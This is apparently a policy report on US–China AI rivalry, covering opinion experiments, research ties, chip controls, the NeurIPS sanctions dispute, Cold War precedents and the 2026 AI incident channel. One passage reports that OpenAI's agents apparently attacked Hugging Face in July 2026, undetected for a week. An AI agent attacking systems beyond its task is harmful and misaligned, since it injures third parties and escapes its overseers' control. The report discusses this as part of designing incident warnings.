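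Other evidence about the effect of American rhetoric on China is ambiguous. Since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict chip exports on a large scale, Chinese leaders have had export controls as well as rhetoric to respond to. If China now tries harder to reach AGI, the reason could be the controls or the success of American models rather than the rhetoric. The Action Plan's language was more combative than Biden's, yet China's AI+ plan, released soon afterwards, still did not mention AGI. A few weeks may have been too short for a response, and the mention of general AI the following March could be a delayed response or a coincidence.

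### Experiments on opinion

Experiments can test the first step, whether talk of a race changes what people think. The most direct test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles, or none. The first article urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The second, quoting Musk, warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of humanity. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

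The article about staying ahead had little effect on either answer. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. That result is uncertain because it was one of six comparisons, and the Hawking article contained the same warning but did not have the same effect.

A bigger limitation is that all the participants, including those who read no article, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of the different articles, but not the effect of talking about a race in the first place. It does show that people can support both competition and cooperation. Support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation (a correlation of −0.05). If people saw the contest as zero-sum, those who favoured one should have tended to oppose the other.

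An experiment in China found a clearer effect. Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition over AI or of American sanctions (*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, 2025). The reminders made them more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially if they were men or had been to college. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason. Talk of rivalry may thus help Chinese companies obtain data, much as OpenAI hoped it would help with copyright. But the experiment measured what people said they would share, and they may share less in practice.

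Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China and found support for the idea that people in a declining power worry more about unequal gains from economic cooperation. That would make ψ higher among Americans than among Chinese, at least in trade.

In a pilot reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage a new technology. Higher scores meant more encouragement.

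| Technology | American | From a friendly country | From a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Advanced | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Participants were less welcoming to a competitor's technology when it was advanced, although an advanced product should be more useful to them. Scores for friendly countries' technology fell by the same 0.3 points, so the drop may reflect wariness of depending on any foreign supplier rather than concern about the gap with a competitor. With so few participants, it could also be chance. Outside the laboratory, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States soon after its release in January 2025.

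### From opinion to policy

These experiments recorded what members of the public said, usually minutes after reading something. None tested officials, tracked legislation or measured an effect on policy. The claim that race talk changes what governments do rests on case histories such as that of SB 1047, in which the effects of lobbying, belief and real Chinese progress are hard to separate.

Surveys give some idea of how closely policy follows opinion. RAND asked 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 how important it was for their country to lead in AI, and 72% rated it 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public, like the government, sees AI as a contest the country must win. But Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more modest support. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% said leading was extremely or very important.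 That share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was only 26% among people under 30, compared with 56% among those aged 65 or over.

Pew also found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI, while 12% think the United States is. By most tests, American models are months ahead. Many people who hear warnings about falling behind therefore already believe the United States is behind.

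Neither survey asked what people would give up to lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made registered voters choose in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll in which rules for AI were also more popular than American leadership in technology, though a campaign by artists who want such rules paid for the poll. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules. On average they favoured safety over innovation and international over national regulation.

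Chinese opinion is similarly mixed. In *China Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,506 people, 73% saw the United States as a threat, but respondents named trade, security and technological innovation as the areas of both greatest threat and greatest mutual interest. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, found that only 17% considered the United States a friend, but most wanted a mixture of cooperation and containment. The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Xiao's centre, CISS, likewise found that people thought Washington was trying to contain China and still supported economic cooperation. People in China may answer political questions cautiously, but they had little reason to hide any hostility to the United States.

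If American policy followed these opinions, its AI rules would be stricter than Trump has been willing to accept. The mismatch fits the argument about organised interests, though voters may also care too little about AI rules to punish a politician who ignores them. Either way, changing public opinion of China would probably do less for joint action than giving powerful companies a stake in it. OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws. Washington could offer the same relief in return for binding limits that take effect once China adopts them too. Companies that wanted the relief would then have a reason to lobby for an agreement.

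## What has happened to shared research, technology and standards

The last step of the claim is that shared arrangements decay once each government cares about being ahead of the other. Some have clearly shrunk since 2018, when the United States began to restrict visas for Chinese students and prosecute scientists with links to China. It is harder to tell how much rivalry contributed, because law, military security, ordinary commerce and China's own growth would have changed some of these arrangements even if neither country cared who was ahead.

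### Joint papers

Chinese and American scientists wrote about four times as many joint AI papers in 2021 as in 2010. But the number grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period, according to Stanford University figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that the collaboration peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The two counts differ on the timing, but both suggest that rapid growth had ended by 2021.

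Zhang also found that the joint share of publications has fallen. This is weaker evidence of decline, because the share can fall while the number of joint papers rises. That happened in Chinese science as a whole, according to Wagner's *The Securitization of Science* (2026). Papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 23% of China's output in 2018 to 18% in 2025, but their number rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, because papers by Chinese authors alone grew faster. In AI, China published three times as many papers as the United States in 2025, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). At that ratio, only about a third of Chinese papers would have an American co-author even if every American paper had a Chinese one.

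Wagner also compared fields and found that collaboration fell least in those with military uses, where it should have fallen most if American security rules were driving foreign partners away. The foreign co-authored share dropped by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and similar fields, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Wagner concludes that researchers kept their most valuable partnerships despite the added trouble, and that China's growing capacity at home explains much of the general decline.

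The data cover partners from all countries, so a gain in European co-authors could hide a loss of American ones. Percentage points can also mislead, because a drop from 20% to 15% cuts a field's share of joint papers by a quarter, while a larger drop from 50% to 40% cuts it by only a fifth. Wagner doesn't claim to have measured the effect of any policy.

Scientists may also have changed how they describe their work. In a preliminary sample of computer science papers, Wagner found that authors in China used fewer security-related words after 2018, while the worldwide average rose. They may have been avoiding attention or moved to other topics.

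Interviews give more direct evidence of fear. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at another American university said everyone overreacts to be safe. One cause of this fear is the China Initiative, an American campaign against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. The pandemic also reduced travel in those years, so the timing alone can't separate its effects from those of the initiative.

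Zhang sees research splitting into one cluster around China and another around the United States. Other countries had not clearly aligned with either one by 2021. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that Japan, Canada, Italy, Australia, France and Spain had all become more closely tied to both China and the United States. Japan's ties grew faster with China, and France's with the United States.

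### Where researchers work

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who earned their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed long term, a similar share, so rivalry had not caused a mass departure from this group.

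But the group included only people who had already arrived. At the 2019 conference, 56% of leading researchers with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States, and by 2022 more of them were staying in China. The change looks less like a loss for the United States when these researchers are counted as a share of all leading researchers. In 2019, 59% of leading researchers worked at American institutions, and 27% of those had Chinese first degrees. In 2022 the figures were 42% and, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38%. By these figures, people with Chinese first degrees working at American institutions made up about 16% of all leading researchers in both years. The number working in China grew much faster, but some of that growth would have happened without any rivalry as Chinese universities and companies improved.

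Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, studied the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 53.5% had worked only at Chinese institutions, which shows that a leading company can now recruit most of its researchers without relying on American training. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, but this is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to be in China.

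A few returning researchers can still matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and that training helped him found Moonshot, a Chinese competitor to American AI companies. American start-ups now benefit from using Moonshot's open Kimi models.

### The NeurIPS dispute

A dispute arose in 2026 over the conference that supplied the names for these studies. While it was still unsettled, Babic suspected political pressure, but later evidence suggests the cause was a mistake.

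On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that barred papers from institutions under American sanctions. It linked to a government search tool that covers many kinds of restrictions, including those on Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. The conference had previously excluded only people and organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the government often uses against militants and drug traffickers, according to Baptista of Reuters.

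Chinese institutions had become central to the conference. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The response was therefore quick:

- On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting and reviewing papers, and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences.
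- On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also objected, as Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reports.
- On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference. It also said that it would no longer count the year's NeurIPS papers as achievements in its own assessments.

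Two researchers at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, declined senior roles at the NeurIPS conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Later on 27 March, the organisers apologised and restored the narrower rule. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never meant to exclude more people than the law required.

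American law requires some exclusions from academic publishing and conferences. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains that reviewing, editing and publishing count as services, which Americans may not provide to people on the Treasury's sanctions list. Even the special permits that let residents of Iran take part in conferences don't cover people on that list, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024). But the wider restrictions limit business with Chinese companies and have no rules about academic publishing, as *Wired* noted in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

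The narrow rule therefore came from the law, while the wider one, which lasted four days, was a mistake. Rivalry made that mistake more likely, because so many Chinese companies are under American restrictions and a cautious organiser will exclude too many people rather than too few. Rivalry better explains the response in China, where CAST still refused to count NeurIPS papers after the organisers had apologised, and national scientific bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. A former area chair told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared seeming "politically incorrect" at home.

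Researchers attend a leading conference because they expect the best of their peers to be there. If enough Chinese scientists attend a separate conference, NeurIPS becomes less useful to everyone else, and a Chinese scientist gains little by returning alone. A mistake can therefore do lasting damage even if the organisers quickly correct it.

### Chips

Since October 2022 the American government has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI processors and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and the government tightened the limits in 2023 to cover them. In 2025 it first stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, and then allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 for a 25% fee, but exports were still described as "minimal" in July 2026.

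The case for controls is that it is hard to know how a buyer will use a chip. An American exporter can't check after delivery whether a processor is training models for a hospital or an army. The United States has also barred arms sales to China since 1989, long before either country led in AI. Some controls on chips would probably exist even if the two countries weren't competing over AI.

Yet the controls are aimed at more than weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls' explicit purpose as protecting an American advantage in AI. That purpose concerns the gap between the two countries, although Powell would add that a government may value the gap because it fears attack. A limit based on a chip's computing power is consistent with either motive.

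The 25% fee is more revealing, because it doesn't make an H200 any less useful to an army. The explanation may be commercial, or it may be that a fee can make a sale acceptable to a government that cares moderately about the gap. Suppose a shipment is worth 1 point to the United States and 4 to China, and that Washington subtracts 0.3 points for every point China gains (ψ = 0.3). The sale is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to Washington, so it blocks the sale. If the fee moves half a point from China to the United States, the sale is worth 1.5 − 1.05 = 0.45, and Washington allows it. This works only if Chinese buyers bear the fee through higher prices, because a fee absorbed by Nvidia only moves money from an American company to the American government.

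American export controls have reduced Nvidia's sales and Chinese developers' access to computing power. Beijing has also held back the trade, which helps Huawei. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, even after Washington had allowed the sales. Low exports are therefore not a measure of American policy alone, since either government can stop the trade.

Separate chip industries could also make a safety agreement harder to check. An inspection device built into American processors would reveal nothing about a Chinese data centre that used only Chinese processors. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that work with any make of processor, but the technology is at an early stage.

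### Models and the companies that make them

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. The companies would object even if another American company copied their models. The copying becomes a matter of national rivalry when the government treats it as a threat to the nation as well as a dispute over property.

In June 2026 foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models. The suspension also applied to citizens of allied countries, so a wish to stay ahead of China can't be the whole explanation. Fear of misuse could explain a rule this broad, and so could fear that Chinese developers would reach the models through users in other countries.

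China has also restricted access. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents, for $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese regulators were reviewing whether the purchase had broken investment rules, and had reportedly barred two Manus executives from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). China later blocked the purchase. Governments often review foreign takeovers, and the United States has a committee that screens them for national security risks. But if Manus was worth more to Meta than to its owners, the sale would have benefited both companies, and Beijing gave up that gain to keep the technology and the people who built it.

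Despite these restrictions, models move between the two countries more easily than chips or companies do. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have changed how others in the industry work. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models, such as attracting users who would not otherwise trust or notice the companies. As long as they keep publishing, American companies can use their work without an agreement between the governments.

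### Rival institutions and similar rules

In July 2025, within days of each other, the United States and China released different plans for working with other countries on AI. The United States promised to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for international rules and shared development, and Beijing proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Each offer would give its sponsor influence, because countries that buy an American package would depend on American suppliers, and hosting the organisation would let China shape its agenda.

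Neither offer had to replace anything that the two countries already shared, so the offers are better evidence of competition for partners than of decay. Bucknall and colleagues think that the most influential of the older standards bodies still function well. They note that companies and governments often use these bodies to promote their own interests, and that China has made foreign companies operating there follow standards that favour Chinese companies, but they consider such misuse the exception.

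Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024), researchers at Cambridge University, see more agreement than the rival offers suggest. For *Moving beyond competition*, they examined 714 policy documents from 2016 to March 2024. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand and mapped how the themes connected. They concluded that the organisations' approaches complement one another, and that countries could most readily work together on agriculture, education, health care, the environment and cybersecurity.

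| Organisation | Documents | Is China a member? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, a club of mostly rich economies | 363 | No |
| NATO, the Western military alliance | 145 | No |
| World Trade Organization | 143 | Yes |
| United Nations | 63 | Yes |

The documents are a poor guide to whether the United States and China agree, because 71% come from organisations to which China doesn't belong. When the study came out, the Bennett School's *Global opportunities for AI policy in 2025* (2024) described the organisations as Western-anchored. Members may also have signed up to much more in these documents than they were willing to do.

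The project later added documents from regional bodies in Africa, Asia and the Pacific and from the G20 group of large economies, bringing the total to 1,041. Turobov (2026) uses these documents in *Beyond the AI arms race* to argue that different rules can do the same job, which he calls functional equivalence. To keep AI decisions accountable, for example, the Pacific group APEC relies on officials who approve a system's use, while the South-East Asian group ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. Turobov thinks both approaches allow people to examine and correct the decisions, so neither group needs to copy the other.

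The example also shows why two rules should be treated as equivalent only after testing whether they give similar protection in practice. An official's approval doesn't help citizens who never learn that a machine was involved, and even those who are notified need somebody to appeal to.

Differences between American and Chinese rules do not necessarily mean that cooperation has weakened. Each country could test its models for dangerous abilities in its own way, as long as each could trust the other's results. Incident warnings would still need a common format. Where the rules can differ, the two governments also avoid a dispute over whose standard to adopt.

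### What rivals can share at little risk

Some sharing would be risky even if both governments wanted it. Bucknall and colleagues examined how joint work on AI safety between rivals could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets, or give one side a chance to harm the other, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then assessed four areas of this work against these risks.

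| Area | Judgement | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Easier | They can confirm a known fact, such as how much computing a training run used, without revealing new abilities. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security. |
| Shared protocols and good practice | Easier | They mostly write down what both sides already know, but either side may try to turn the process to its advantage. |
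| Shared computers and software | Harder | Equipment for safety research can also train more capable models, and a partner could tamper with it. |
| Tests of what models can do | Harder | Methods that draw out a model's full abilities could help a rival improve its own, and tests of hacking may expose secrets. |

These are the judgements of researchers, most of them at Western institutions, not measurements of what happened when rivals worked together. The areas are also broad, and the risk varies within each. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could safely share tests for false or biased answers, although they rate testing as one of the harder areas. Conversely, a verification tool might contain a hidden weakness that let one side fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

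Cooperation in the easier areas should also survive considerable rivalry. A common definition of an AI incident that helped both countries equally would, like a neutral standard, be acceptable to both at any ψ below 1. But the United States would reject a joint computing centre that brought it 1 point and China 3 if ψ were above about 0.33.

China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still was in 2022, the last year with complete data, although most American safety papers had no foreign authors. Rivalry can still discourage harmless work if scientists don't know what the authorities will later object to. A finding that protocols are low-risk won't reassure a professor who is afraid to give a talk at a Chinese university. Governments could reduce that fear by publishing a list of safety topics on which researchers may work together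 without seeking permission.

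## Agreements between rivals, from the Cold War to the US–China talks of 2026

Scientists can share safety work without a treaty, but governments need an official agreement to warn each other of dangers or to limit development. The United States and the Soviet Union reached both kinds of agreement while each was preparing for nuclear war with the other, so hostility alone doesn't rule them out. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but not to limit what either develops.

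### Three Cold War agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock. The agreement was almost purely a matter of coordination, because neither government gave up a weapon and either would have endangered itself as well as the other by neglecting its end of the line. It therefore needed no inspectors. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. The line, with newer equipment, remained in use after the Soviet Union dissolved.

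The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 followed years of dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement helped the navies coordinate by giving their ships common signals. It also banned mock attacks, which was cooperation because each side gave up a tactic its captains had used to intimidate the other. The other ship's crew could easily see any breach, so inspectors were again unnecessary. Officers from both navies met regularly to discuss complaints, and this agreement also outlasted the Cold War.

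The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same week, was a form of cooperation that required a real sacrifice from both sides. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty therefore limited each side to two defensive sites, and later to one. Each side used satellites to check on the other. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. Detecting the violation was easier than correcting it, and the Soviet government admitted it only in 1989. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build wider defences.

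The United States and the Soviet Union needed little more than a scare to agree to the hotline and the naval agreement. The ABM Treaty also required satellites to verify compliance and rough parity in long-range missiles, which the Soviet Union had reached by about 1970. Missile defences were easier to limit because they were expensive and worked badly. The United States shut its only permitted site in 1976, within months of opening it.

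A limit on AI would be harder to agree on. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are doing. A training run takes weeks or months, whereas a radar takes years to build. Private companies control most advanced AI, and it is far more useful to them than missile defences were to the superpowers. There is also no agreement that the two countries are level. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But an American lead may also make limits harder to agree on, because holding both countries to the same level would erase it.

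### The first talks on AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. The United States had begun large-scale restrictions on chip exports to China 13 months earlier. Because the two governments agreed only to talk, neither had to give anything up, and there was nothing to inspect.

The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America led the Chinese side. Beijing's choice of specialists in American affairs rather than technology may mean that the two governments expected different kinds of meeting.

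The two governments issued no joint statement and gave different accounts of the exchange. A Chinese account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa described it as professional and constructive, but added that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House mentioned its concern about misuse of AI, including by China.

In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet in Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. This was formally cooperation, since each side renounced something that might one day let it respond faster. It was probably a small concession, because neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. Neither could check the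 other's command system either, so the statement is better evidence of their intentions than of their conduct.

The Geneva talks ended when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. The State Department's technology post also disappeared. A channel that depends on particular officials can therefore end without anyone deciding to close it. The Lima statement, which needed no staff, formally remained in place.

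### From Beijing to Washington

Little more happened between the governments until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The White House had not confirmed this, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, although Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opened with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, the summit had helped give discussion of AI a more practical framework.

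By July officials were planning AI talks for September, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that these would be the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

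The rivalry was also intensifying. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to lead the American side, said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won in AI, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The same day, three American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American models, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that Bessent has also ruled out a pause because he said China wouldn't observe one.

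The talks still went ahead, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading the first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Two days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in small ways.

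| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", including systems that don't surpass people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless if both governments mean the same technology, but a duty officer would need to know whether an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot.

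The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Asked whether bilateral talks were enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump was more concerned with protecting the American lead, which he put at one to two years, well above the four to eight months in most recent measurements. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out "putting on brakes".

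The advantage of placing the dialogue under the trade talks is that Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and have other reasons to keep meeting. The risk is that the AI talks could end if the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027, collapses. A dispute over another issue has already interrupted the two countries' military talks. China called off meetings on safety at sea in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and didn't resume them until 2024. Officers held another round in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

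### What the November summit produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda than the September texts had. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgement in charge. He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Bucknall and colleagues, who assessed which safety work rivals could safely share, would probably find general testing advice easier to exchange than methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities.

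Six days later, the American government tightened its chip controls again. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi used the meeting to call for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for overall relations, but China's account gave no details or deadline and didn't mention chips. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

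On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a more specific understanding that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

These are very different promises. If a general approved an operation and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would satisfy the second promise but seem to break the first. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding. No agreed text therefore settles which promise the presidents meant.

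If the understanding covers individual attacks, it requires cooperation, because each military would give up some speed and want to know that the other had done the same. An outside observer can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike, or whether that person had time to do more than press a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. The United States is also expanding in this area. Its secretary of war announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Without a written rule or a way to verify compliance, the understanding gives neither military much reason to change its plans.

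Trump said after the summit that the two countries would introduce "joint guardrails", and that he and Xi wanted moderate safety regulations. In September he had said that they both wanted to leave AI as it was. But he also repeated, according to Frudd, that whoever wins in this technology wins, and he opposed any rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI session. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri described the session in the Chinese outlet Caixin as still forthcoming. It is unclear whether it took place. Abiri wanted the governments' next topic to be what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the talks from coordination to cooperation, because a developer could release its model sooner by skipping the required steps.

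### What an incident channel needs

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The military line between the two countries shows that a working connection is of little use if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused.

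An AI channel also has a problem that the Cold War hotline didn't have, because a government may not know that an AI system in its country has attacked someone. In 1963 each leader could expect to know if his own forces had launched a missile. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026), the company's agents carried out the attack on 11–13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Washington might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for a week.

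Companies therefore have to report serious incidents to their own governments first, as Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. They also have to report quickly. SB 53, a 2025 California law, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. That is far too slow for a warning meant to prevent retaliation, though it may be fast enough for a regulator studying what went wrong.

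The governments then need a shared threshold for reporting incidents. If it is too low, the officers on duty may receive so many reports that they overlook an important one, and if it is too high, a dangerous event may go unreported. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning, whereas Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a hospital's network but did no damage would count under Triolo's rule but might not under Chan's.

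Whether a government discloses an incident also depends on what caused it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to announce an accident but won't announce its own attack, though it might warn of an attack by criminals operating from its territory.

Chinese officials appear to be considering similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November session to discuss what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. It also listed how soon a government must give a warning, what information to share, and what to do if a government fails to give a warning. The last item would require cooperation, since it implies that a government may be tempted to stay silent.

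Both ends of the channel need technical staff who can judge whether a report is plausible and what to do about it. Triolo suggested these staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Sisson added that a warning involving nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly, so the staff also need authority to interrupt them.

The recipient also has to believe the warning. Suppose that China detects an intrusion from American computers and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack. Washington then sends a message saying it was an accident. The message reassures Beijing only to the extent that an attacker would be less likely to send it than a government that had caused a real accident. The table gives three cases with invented numbers.

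| Case | Accidents that lead to a message | Attacks disguised by the same message | Chance of an attack after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple message | 100% | 50% | 18% |
| Companies report only some accidents in time | 60% | 50% | 26% |
| The message helps China stop the intrusion | 100% | 5% | 2% |

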